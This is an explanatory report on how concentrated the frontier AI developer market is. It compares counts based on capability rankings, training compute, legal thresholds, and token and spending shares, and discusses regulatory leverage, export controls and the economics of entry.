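# Concentration in the frontier AI industry: how few developers there are, and what that means for regulation and resilience

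## Background: the companies, what they sell and how governments deal with them

The frontier AI industry consists of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models and sell access to them. About ten organisations come up regularly in discussions of the industry, nearly all American or Chinese, and a strict definition would include fewer. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for a market's output, sales or capacity. In this market it concerns governments as much as customers, because a government may regulate a developer, buy from it and control who abroad can use its models, sometimes all in the same year.

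### Making a model and selling it

Most of the products are large language models, programs that read and write text and computer code. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the market, classes them as foundation models, which are large models that a developer first trains on vast amounts of data and can then adapt to particular tasks. Training starts with a neural network, in effect a very long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The developer cuts text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and has the network predict each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The developer then trains the model further on sample answers,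 human ratings and tasks with checkable results, until it follows instructions usefully.

A developer pays for the computing needed to build a model before it has sold anything, then pays again to run the finished model, since every answer takes time on the same kinds of chip. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document that the developer Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, put the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. That sum covers computing of every kind over many years, so it is not the price of a model, but it gives an idea of the scale.

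Customers reach a model in one of three ways. Members of the public mostly use an app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, free or for a monthly subscription. Businesses and programmers tend to use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. In both cases the model stays on machines controlled by the developer or its cloud partners, who can cut off a customer or a whole country. The third way is for the developer to publish the model's weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware download the model and run it outside the developer's control.

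Developers usually bill API use by the token, with one price for tokens the model reads and a higher one for tokens it writes. If the prices are $3 and $15 per million, a request with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 1,000-token answer costs 4.5 cents. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with little supervision, might make 200 such requests to finish one job, which would then cost $9. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* traced Anthropic's income to more customers running more agents, with each task using more tokens. Businesses supplied roughly 80 percent of its revenue, and by April 2026 more than 1,000 customers were spending at a rate above $1 million a year.

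The same analyst called this revenue repeatable but not necessarily contractual. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's profile of the company, likewise describes API customers as paying per token with no minimum commitment. By contrast, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least about $121.3 billion to Google up to July 2033 and at least $110 billion to Amazon up to April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". A developer in this position has fixed bills but many customers who are free to leave, so an order that keeps customers away immediately reduces its revenue without reducing those bills.

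### What counts as frontier

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model can lose that status as others improve. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead when Korinek and Vipra first circulated their study in September 2023. By November 2024, they counted sixteen laboratories whose models surpassed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking, and matching it no longer put a developer at the frontier. The definition doesn't specify how near to the highest capability a model must be, and much of the disagreement over how many frontier developers there are is about where to draw that line.

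A frontier developer is an organisation that trains frontier models itself, rather than adapting or reselling them. A firm that builds a legal research tool on Anthropic's Claude models is not a frontier developer. Reselling Claude does not make Amazon one either, but Amazon also trains its own models, the Nova series. Whether it counts as a frontier developer depends on how capable those models are.

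An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer publishes, so that others can run it without the developer's permission. The term refers only to how a model is distributed, so a frontier model can also be open-weight. The licence may still impose conditions. Meta gave away its Llama models, for example, but the licence excluded companies with 700 million or more monthly users. Korinek and Vipra suggest that Meta gave the models away because its advertising business had little to lose from free models and because, after a late start, it had few other ways to matter in the market. Open weights matter to governments mainly because nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them.

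### The chain of supply

The AI supply chain has four steps. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design specialised chips, and manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, produce them. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, install the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power. Developers use that power to train and run models. Application companies then build products on the models, such as coding tools, customer-service systems, and software for hospitals or banks. This report focuses on the developers and discusses the other companies where they affect them.

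It helps to consider each step separately because a market can have many sellers at one step and few at the next. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) describes four futures for the industry that differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. In one, models become cheap generic goods. In another, only the largest technology companies can afford to make them. Gahntz finds a risk of excessive concentration in all four, but at different steps, and expects the suppliers of chips and computing to do well in every one. Even a large number of developers could therefore depend on a few suppliers.

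The firms operate at more than one step. Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee, own part of the company and sell competing models. Lichtenberg reports that sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic told investors that these arrangements also let the cloud companies see its prices and commercial terms. The chip suppliers Nvidia, AMD and TSMC have also bought shares in Anthropic, as part of a $26 billion private sale that accompanied its stock market listing.

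### The developers and their owners

These are the developers that matter most in December 2026, with their main model families or products where the name differs from the company's.

| Developer | Home country | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT, ChatGPT) | United States | Private company under the control of a nonprofit foundation |
| Anthropic (Claude) | United States | Listed company; its founders hold a majority of ordinary votes |
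| Google (Gemini) | United States | Part of Alphabet, a listed company |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (Grok) | United States | Part of SpaceX, a listed company under Elon Musk's control |
| Meta (Llama) | United States | Listed company, owner of Facebook |
| DeepSeek | China | Grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | Listed company |
| Zhipu AI (GLM) | China | Listed company |
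| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | China | Start-up with outside investors |
| Mistral AI | France | Founders and outside investors, among them the Dutch firm ASML |

Mistral is on the list because it is the leading European developer. Gahntz writes that Europe lacks frontier labs, and by that judgement Mistral is not a frontier developer. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, grew partly out of DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014 and later merged with its own research group.

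OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a profit-making subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 that subsidiary has been a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that at the time of the change the OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors 47 percent. Those percentages are out of date. In February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. The three would hold about 13 percent if they paid the full amount for new shares, and every earlier holding would shrink in proportion. The foundation controls the company whatever its percentage, because it alone appoints the directors. OpenAI is not yet listed on a stock market.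 The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reported early talks about private investment at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more.

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, listed on Nasdaq in New York on 19 November 2026. Amazon then held 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent, all in non-voting shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz expects the founders to prevail in practice, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

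Musk's company has changed its corporate structure the most. xAI merged with SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, early in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). SpaceX had listed its shares in June. Musk holds 84 percent of its votes, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an industry newsletter. By late November, directors were negotiating a merger with the carmaker Tesla. Musk argued that the merger would allow closer cooperation on chip design, robotics and software (Rao and Hoffman, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*).

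Only a small number of people matter to a government dealing with these three companies. One company's decisions rest largely with a foundation board that had eight members after the 2025 restructuring, another's with seven founders and a trust, and the third's with one man.

### Three roles of government

Governments deal with these firms first as regulators, setting or enforcing rules. For example, the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is headquartered, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had authority over its nonprofit's assets under laws that are not specific to AI. They could have sued to block OpenAI's restructuring, which the company completed only after nearly a year of talks with them.

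Governments are also customers. OpenAI counts them among the organisations that build services on its platform, and a ministry that does so pays for a model much as a bank would. The government can withhold payment, and the company can withhold the service. In 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic publicly disputed the terms on which the military could use Claude.

The third role belongs to a developer's home government, which can restrict what the developer supplies to foreigners. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American export law can treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reported that the order applied to such foreigners too, including Anthropic's own employees. The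 department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

The US government can regulate American AI developers, buy their models and stop them from supplying other countries. Most other governments can at most regulate the models sold in their territory and buy them. They have no say when another country's authorities stop the supply.

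### Two questions

Having few developers can both strengthen and weaken regulatory leverage, which is a government's ability to change what developers do with consequences it is willing to accept. Officials who have five companies to watch can get to know each of them well. However, they will also find any one of the five harder to do without than one of fifty, and the companies know this.

The other question is whether having few developers makes supply fragile. A regulatory shock is a sudden government act that removes or restricts a developer or one of its models. Resilience is the market's ability to keep customers supplied after a shock, judged by how much supply is lost and for how long. With few developers, each shock removes a larger share of supply. How much customers suffer depends on whether the remaining developers have a good enough substitute and the spare computing capacity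 to run it.

Regulation and resilience affect each other. A government's threat against a developer is more credible when customers could replace that developer's models within days, because carrying out the threat would then do the country little harm.

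## How many frontier developers there are

There are several reasonable counts of frontier developers, because people who ask for one want to know different things. In mid-September 2026, three companies had a model within a point of the top score on a well-known capability index. By mid-2025, twelve organisations had trained a model large enough to meet the European Union's main test for systemic risk. By customer spending, the market looks more like two or three firms.

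### Capability near the best model

Frontier models are defined by their capability, so a ranking is the obvious place to start counting their developers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines many test results into a single score called the Intelligence Index. OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many developers' models, publishes the scores of the models it carries. According to OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max shared first place in mid-September with 53.4 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 52.8. The rest of the top ten, down to 43.8 points, included models from three more developers, Zhipu AI, SpaceXAI and Moonshot AI. The count is therefore three developers with a strict cutoff and six with a looser one.

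Google had no model in that top ten, although almost everyone would count it as a frontier developer. A count on a single date can miss a company that is between releases, and it also misses any model that a developer has finished but not released. Several of the scores came from settings that allow the most computing per answer, which many customers would not pay for. Each score is also an average over tasks, so a model lower on the list may still be the best at one of them.

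Lists based on expert judgement also depend on when they are made. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave examples of frontier models from eight developers as of March 2025: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. Four of the eight had no model in the September 2026 top ten, which included models from Zhipu and Moonshot, two developers not among the report's examples.

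### Training compute

Regulators have preferred to measure the computing used to train a model, because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. The two most important legal thresholds are 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion) and 10²⁶.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, had found 33 released models trained with more than an estimated 10²⁵ operations, from twelve developers. OpenAI had trained eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, Mistral, xAI, Zhipu and the American start-up Inflection had two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco had one each. Only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10²⁶.

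Epoch's list includes Aramco, which few people would call a frontier developer, but omits DeepSeek and Alibaba, which Bommasani and colleagues counted as frontier. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took about 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. Some developers get more capability than others from the same amount of compute. The compute estimates are also rough. Many developers do not publish the figures, so Epoch often had to infer them from test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known compute, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models appeared to fall below 10²⁵, but Epoch could not rule out that they had reached it.

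Past training runs are also a weak guide to who could train the next large model, which depends partly on how much computing power each developer has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide (Google DeepMind's runs from 1 to 2.5 million), and the totals include chips used to answer customers' requests. Still, the fifth developer had about a third as much as the first, so the five were at least roughly comparable. Epoch chose the five in advance and included no Chinese company, so the comparison cannot show how many other developers have similar computing power.

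### Who falls under the law

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission has held compliance talks with these providers since 2025, and on 2 August 2026 it gained the power to fine them. Epoch's list of twelve developers is only a starting point for counting these providers, because the Act does not apply to models that nobody offers in the EU, and developers have trained many more models since mid-2025. A transitional period also covers models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, which would include nearly all of Epoch's 33 if their developers offered them there. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) recommends that providers establish which of their models the rules already apply to and document why.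 A fair guess is that about a dozen firms have these extra duties, quite possibly excluding Aramco and including one or two newer Chinese developers.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a higher threshold, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under both laws, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The two laws differ in scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York exempts universities that do academic research and limits its law to models developed, deployed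 or operated at least partly in the state. California's law has no exemption for universities and is not expressly limited to developers based in California.

The difference in thresholds affects which laws apply to particular firms. Epoch estimated that Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is above the EU threshold and far below the one in California and New York. On that model alone, Mistral would have duties under the EU's law but not under either state's.

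A reasonable estimate is that there are five large frontier developers, the same American companies whose chips Epoch counted. Epoch notes that a million H100s could handle dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, and it puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. All five could therefore easily complete a single run above 10²⁶, though not all of them have published proof of one. All five also pass the revenue test, OpenAI and Anthropic on their own sales, and Google, Meta and SpaceXAI through the groups they belong to. Alibaba would count too if it has trained a model that large and the state can enforce its law against a Chinese company. But a start-up that trained such a model before it had sold anything would stay in the lower tier, however dangerous the model was.

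New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk. Danny Tobey of the law firm DLA Piper suggested in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the two states' rules may become the national standard in practice. But the rules may not last, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a lighter national standard, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the two states' laws prime targets.

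A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because training runs keep growing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many more. They assumed that the computing available for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year and that 40 percent of it, later 30 percent, would be used to train models for release. They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used roughly 90 percent of it. They ran the calculation 1,000 times to get a median and a 90 percent interval for the total number of models released by the end of each year.

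| Training compute above | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations (EU) | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10²⁶ operations (California, New York) | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 10²⁷ operations | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) |

The method's intervals for 2020 through 2023 contained all the true counts. By April 2026 the European part of the forecast was a practical problem. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

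Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier. A rule covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year, with no upward trend. A factor of about three would catch six to eight. A moving threshold is closer to what most people mean by frontier, and it makes a regulator's workload more predictable. Its weakness is that each new largest training run raises the threshold without making the models below it any safer.

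The forecast covers the number of models and doesn't show that the number of developers will grow. The twelve developers on Epoch's list had almost three large models each, so the number of developers increases more slowly than the number of models. Kumar and Manning also assumed some growth in the number of developers. Their calculation depends heavily on the share of all training compute that goes into the year's largest model. If it is 50 percent, at most two developers can work at that scale, and if it is 5 percent, twenty can. The share was 46 percent in 2020 and about 10 percent in 2024. For 2025 onwards, they gave more weight to low values because they expected more companies to join the leaders. If the cost of the largest runs drives companies out instead, there will be fewer models near the frontier than they forecast.

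### Models released, and an index of concentration

Counting names gives Aramco the same weight as OpenAI. Economists usually allow for size with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same figure. Here that number is 3.3, which is less than four because squaring gives larger firms more weight. The firm with 40 percent of the market contributes more than half of the index. American competition agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, which is equivalent to 5.6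 equal firms. The shares of the few largest firms are enough to calculate a minimum for the index, because the remaining firms can only add to it.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to every layer of the AI supply chain and found that models were the least concentrated, well below chips and refined minerals. One of the figures for models, based on each developer's share of the 2025 frontier model releases in Epoch's data, is about 490, equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares.

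That sample contains 164 models for a single year, about ten times as many as Kumar and Manning expected to be within a factor of ten of the largest. Most of them cannot have been close to the best. The sample also gives a model with millions of users the same weight as one that nobody adopted. The figure of 490 is better evidence that many organisations can now train a respectable large model than that twenty of them are at the frontier.

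The same releases are much more concentrated when grouped by the developer's country. Akimitsu's index by country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to 1.8 countries with equal shares. The 2026 figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models released up to July. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an index of about 4,100, or 2.4 countries. This figure is more reliable and still more than twice the 1,800 mark.

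### Tokens and money

Akimitsu's main figure for the model market is a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of squared market shares) of 1,149, equivalent to 8.7 firms of equal size. It is based on usage on OpenRouter on 20 July 2026, when the largest developer had 19 percent and every other developer had less than 16 percent. Akimitsu left the small developers that OpenRouter groups together out of the sum, so the figure is a minimum. Akimitsu describes it as a proxy for a wider market.

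OpenRouter's data are a rather skewed proxy. A company that has settled on Claude or ChatGPT will usually buy from the developer or a cloud company, and that traffic does not pass through OpenRouter. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered the data for *Economies of Open Intelligence*, their study of open models, but rejected them because the choice of models and the user base are limited and the figures favour models that customers cannot easily reach elsewhere. They used downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, instead. However, an account's downloads can be of models that others developed. Among models less than a year old, lmstudio-community, which repackages other people's models, had the largest share of downloads in the year to August 2025, at 16.4 percent. DeepSeek followed with 9.6 percent.

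By late October the leading developers' shares on OpenRouter had become less even. DeepSeek handled 26.5 percent of requests in the week beginning 19 October, the next two developers handled 20.1 and 18.5 percent, and Anthropic handled only 5.5 percent. The published shares give an index of at least 1,630, equivalent to about six firms of equal size. These shares are based on requests and may not be strictly comparable with the July figure. Around the same time, a free model from the Chinese developer MiniMax processed more tokens in a week than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Token counts give free tokens the same weight as the most expensive ones.

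Vercel, an American company that hosts web applications, runs a similar gateway and publishes shares of both spending and tokens. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that Anthropic took 61 percent of spending in June 2026 and OpenAI 16.1 percent. Those two shares alone give an index of 3,980, equivalent to 2.5 equal firms. The four largest American developers together took 95 percent of spending. Anthropic's share of tokens that month was 32 percent, Google's 24, DeepSeek's 22.6 and OpenAI's 10.3, which gives an index of at least about 2,220. Both indexes cover the same customers and month, so differences in the sample can't explain the gap between them.

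Anthropic's share of spending is larger than its share of tokens because its tokens are more expensive. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reported that in July the average Anthropic token cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from other developers. Suppose customers buy 100 units of tokens, 30 from Anthropic at $4.40 each and 70 from other developers at $1 each. Anthropic receives $132 and the others receive $70 in total, so Anthropic gets 65 percent of the money from 30 percent of the tokens. The actual shares that month were almost exactly the same.

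Customers accept the price difference because they use the models for different tasks. According to Vercel, they first decide how good a model a task needs, then look for the best price among models that good. They can use DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which cost a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token, to sort a million short messages, but they tend to choose an expensive model for a long programming job in which one early error ruins the rest. Even within coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens in July, while Anthropic collected more than four-fifths of the money. Most of the market's revenue goes to the few sellers of expensive models, although the many sellers of cheap models handle a great deal of the traffic.

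Token use may not stay fragmented, however. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) put open-weight models at 62 percent of Vercel's tokens on 22 August, up from 11 percent in April. If one developer, most likely DeepSeek, came to dominate that traffic, token use would also become concentrated, though with a different leader.

Spending is a better measure of concentration than token counts, because a token from a small, cheap model is hardly the same product as one from the best model available, and spending at least weights them by list price. But Vercel's figures ignore discounts, because they value every request at the published list price. They also leave out purchases made directly from developers and all subscriptions to apps such as ChatGPT, which probably makes OpenAI look smaller than it is.

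Other samples do put OpenAI ahead. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of technology chiefs at large companies, found that about 56 percent of their spending on models went to OpenAI. That figure calls for some caution, because the survey is older than Vercel's figures and a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* counts only start-ups, so it leaves out Google, Meta and Alibaba. But the sources agree much more on how concentrated the market is than on who leads it. A 56 percent share puts the index above 3,100 however the rest is divided, and a combined 89 percent for two firms puts it at 3,960 or more, even if they split that share equally.

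| What the shares measure | HHI | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Models released, 2025 (Akimitsu) | about 490 | 20 |
| Usage on OpenRouter, July 2026 (Akimitsu) | at least 1,149 | 8.7 or fewer |
| Requests on OpenRouter, October 2026 | at least 1,630 | 6.1 or fewer |
| Tokens on Vercel, June 2026 | at least 2,220 | 4.5 or fewer |
| Large companies' spending (a16z) | at least 3,100 | 3.2 or fewer |
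| Spending on Vercel, June 2026 | at least 3,980 | 2.5 or fewer |

None of this proves market power, which is a firm's ability to keep prices or terms worse for customers than competition would allow. Anthropic may charge more because customers have no alternative or because its models do the work better, and market share doesn't distinguish between the two. Vercel points out that changing models on its gateway takes one line of code.

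### Paying customers

A third measure is the number of customers. Ramp, which issues corporate cards and pays bills for companies, tracks AI purchases by more than 85,000 American businesses. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8 percent of these businesses paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI.

One business can pay several developers, so these percentages are not market shares, and squaring them would be meaningless. The percentages for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4, but only 56.8 percent of the businesses paid for any AI. At least 28.6 percent must therefore have paid both, which is half of all the businesses that paid for AI. Paying both does not mean that a business could move its work from one to the other. Some may have one team on Claude and another on ChatGPT, with neither able to use the other's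 setup.

Customer numbers are also a poor guide to revenue. Kharazian found that 1 percent of businesses supplied 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earned in the sample. The median business spent $16.32 per employee in the month, while the median among the top 1 percent spent $10,200. Most of that top 1 percent are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies, so the two developers' revenue comes mainly from a few kinds of company as well as a small share of customers.

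Ramp's data leave out consumers, companies abroad and any business that does not use Ramp. They also leave out free use, which probably makes the figure for Google too low, as Ramp (2025) acknowledged, because Google includes Gemini in its Workspace office software at no extra charge. Open-weight models barely appear in the data. DeepSeek had 0.2 percent of the tokens, against more than a fifth on Vercel's gateway in June. This may be partly because some businesses get open models from hosting companies instead of the developer. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* found that 6.1 percent of AI-using businesses paid such hosts in July. Most of the gap must come from differences between the customers, since programmers who build products for the public watch token prices closely, while ordinary American companies buy the two best-known brands.

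### Which count to use

A customer needs to know how many developers could replace its current one. Market shares are a poor guide because they reflect what other customers chose, not what would work. Alibaba tied for first place on the capability index in September, yet its sales through these American channels are small. A customer can get a better count by starting with the developers near the top of a capability ranking, testing their models on its own tasks, and excluding those it cannot use. If its contracts or security rules exclude Chinese models, only Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI remain of the six developers in the September top ten, with Google as the likely fourth option. For simple, high-volume work, the list is much longer.

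A regulator concerned with dangerous capability should ignore sales and count every developer whose models could do serious harm, including any that give their models away. On this view, California's and New York's revenue test serves to spare small companies paperwork and has little to do with risk. Training compute is a workable first filter, provided that officials can revise both the threshold and what it measures. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". The count is about a dozen at the European compute threshold and perhaps half that at the American one, before adding developers such as DeepSeek that reach high capability with less compute.

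Governments that worry about control have to ask who can give the developers orders. For Brazil or Germany, the leading developers fall into two groups, one subject to American export law and the other to Chinese law. Switching from Claude to ChatGPT protects a Brazilian ministry against a failure at Anthropic, but not against an American order that covers both services.

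## Why there are so few, and whether newcomers can challenge them

The only airline on a route may still have to keep fares low if a rival could move a plane there next week. The route is as concentrated as it can be, but the airline has little market power because the route is contestable. Contestability is how easily a new or smaller firm can take business from the leaders. The small number of AI developers is not enough to show that prices will be high or that the leaders will be permanently dominant. Discussions of AI often draw these conclusions from that number alone, without distinguishing between concentration, market power and contestability.

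The airline example works because the rival can withdraw its plane if the route is unprofitable. An AI developer can't recover the money it spent on training if its model turns out worse than the competition and few customers buy it, because the computing time has already been used. Economists call such spending a sunk cost, and it is the main reason there are so few frontier developers.

### Training costs and the number of firms

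Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into three parts. Training the general model is a large fixed cost, the same for a thousand customers as for a hundred million. Adapting the model to a field such as medicine adds a smaller fixed cost for each field. Running the model adds a comparatively small cost for each answer. They cite estimates that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and that spending on computing for frontier models had grown about 3.1-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would reach about $3.8 billion in 2026 and $37 billion in 2028. These extrapolations cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it or the researchers' pay.

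A standard economic model connects this cost to the number of firms. Suppose customers spend a total of S a year on models, and n identical firms share it equally, so each takes in S/n. Every firm knows that selling more pushes the price down. A firm with a large share loses more from a lower price, because the lower price applies to everything it sells, so it holds back more. When total spending is fixed, the share of the price left after running costs works out at exactly 1/n, which is half with two firms and a fifth with five. Each firm therefore earns

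S/n × 1/n = S/n²

before it pays its fixed cost F. Firms keep entering as long as S/n² is at least F, so the number that survives is about

n = √(S/F)

If total sales (S) are $100 billion a year and each firm's fixed cost (F) is $4 billion a year, the market supports five firms. Each sells $20 billion a year and keeps $4 billion after running costs, just enough to cover its fixed cost. If a sixth entered, each would keep only $2.8 billion and all six would lose money. If F is $25 billion, the market supports only two firms, and customers are worse off because the price is twice the running cost, compared with 1.25 times with five firms.

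The square root arises because each extra rival both takes a share of sales and cuts everyone's margin, so spending has to quadruple to support twice as many firms. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) put business spending on AI at $177 billion for the year, more than four times the 2025 figure. That total includes much more than models, and Menlo invests in Anthropic. But if spending on models quadrupled while training costs rose 3.1-fold, the formula would predict about 14 percent more firms. Korinek and Vipra call it unclear whether investment requirements or expected profits will grow faster, so rising training costs alone don't show that the market is heading towards monopoly.

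The economic model assumes that a developer must recover its training costs by selling its AI models, but Google and Meta can cover these costs with advertising revenue, and investors have covered years of losses at other developers. It also assumes fairly mild competition. If the products were identical and firms competed only on price, two firms would be enough to push the price down to the cost of running the models, and neither could recover what it had spent on training. Korinek and Vipra thought the 2024 market was close to that. Such competition can't last without outside money, so a price war may eventually leave fewer firms.

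So far we have taken F as given, but in some industries the firms choose it, as the economist John Sutton pointed out in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). If many customers switch to the best product, a firm gains by outspending its rivals on quality, and the rivals have to match it or fall behind. A quality lead is worth more in a bigger market, so firms spend more there. Suppose this competition always pushes F up to 4 percent of S. The formula then gives five firms in both a $100 billion market and a $1 trillion market, though the larger market gets better models.

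How well this fits AI depends on how many customers insist on the best model. Developers do choose how much to spend on training, and they have kept spending more. But many simple tasks don't need the best model, and a developer can sell models for them without matching that spending. There should therefore be a few developers selling expensive models at the top and a larger number selling cheap ones below, which is roughly how spending and token use divide on Vercel's gateway.

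### The case that the market will concentrate

Korinek and Vipra begin their argument with economies of scale and scope. Economies of scale arise because a developer with more customers spreads the cost of training over more sales. Economies of scope arise because it can sell the same model for copyediting, holiday planning and finding errors in code, so a rival that serves only one industry has a much smaller market from which to recover its costs.

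Another premise is that chips, data and skilled researchers are scarce. An estimate from early 2024 put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at 98 percent. Publishers have also been restricting access to their text. One study found that 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, and such restrictions hurt a start-up more than a company that owns YouTube or Facebook. Skilled researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them away from the leaders. Data looks like the weakest of these barriers because developers can replace some of it with text generated by other models, though this requires more computing power.

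The market could also tip, meaning that one or two firms come to dominate it. Many online platform markets began with many entrants that lost money for years, until the few survivors could charge what they liked. Some of the forces behind that pattern are weak in AI. A ChatGPT user gains little when other people join, and user data is not the main source of better models. But habit still favours the incumbent, and unlike the platforms, an AI developer with the best internal model can use it to build the next one faster and so extend its lead.

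The last premise concerns vertical integration, where a company at one step of the supply chain owns or ties itself to a company at another. A cloud company with its own models could deny computing power to rival developers, or build only its own model into its office software. Korinek and Vipra also see benefits. An integrated company adds one markup instead of two, and it avoids hold-up, in which one partner demands better terms after the other has committed and would find it costly to leave.

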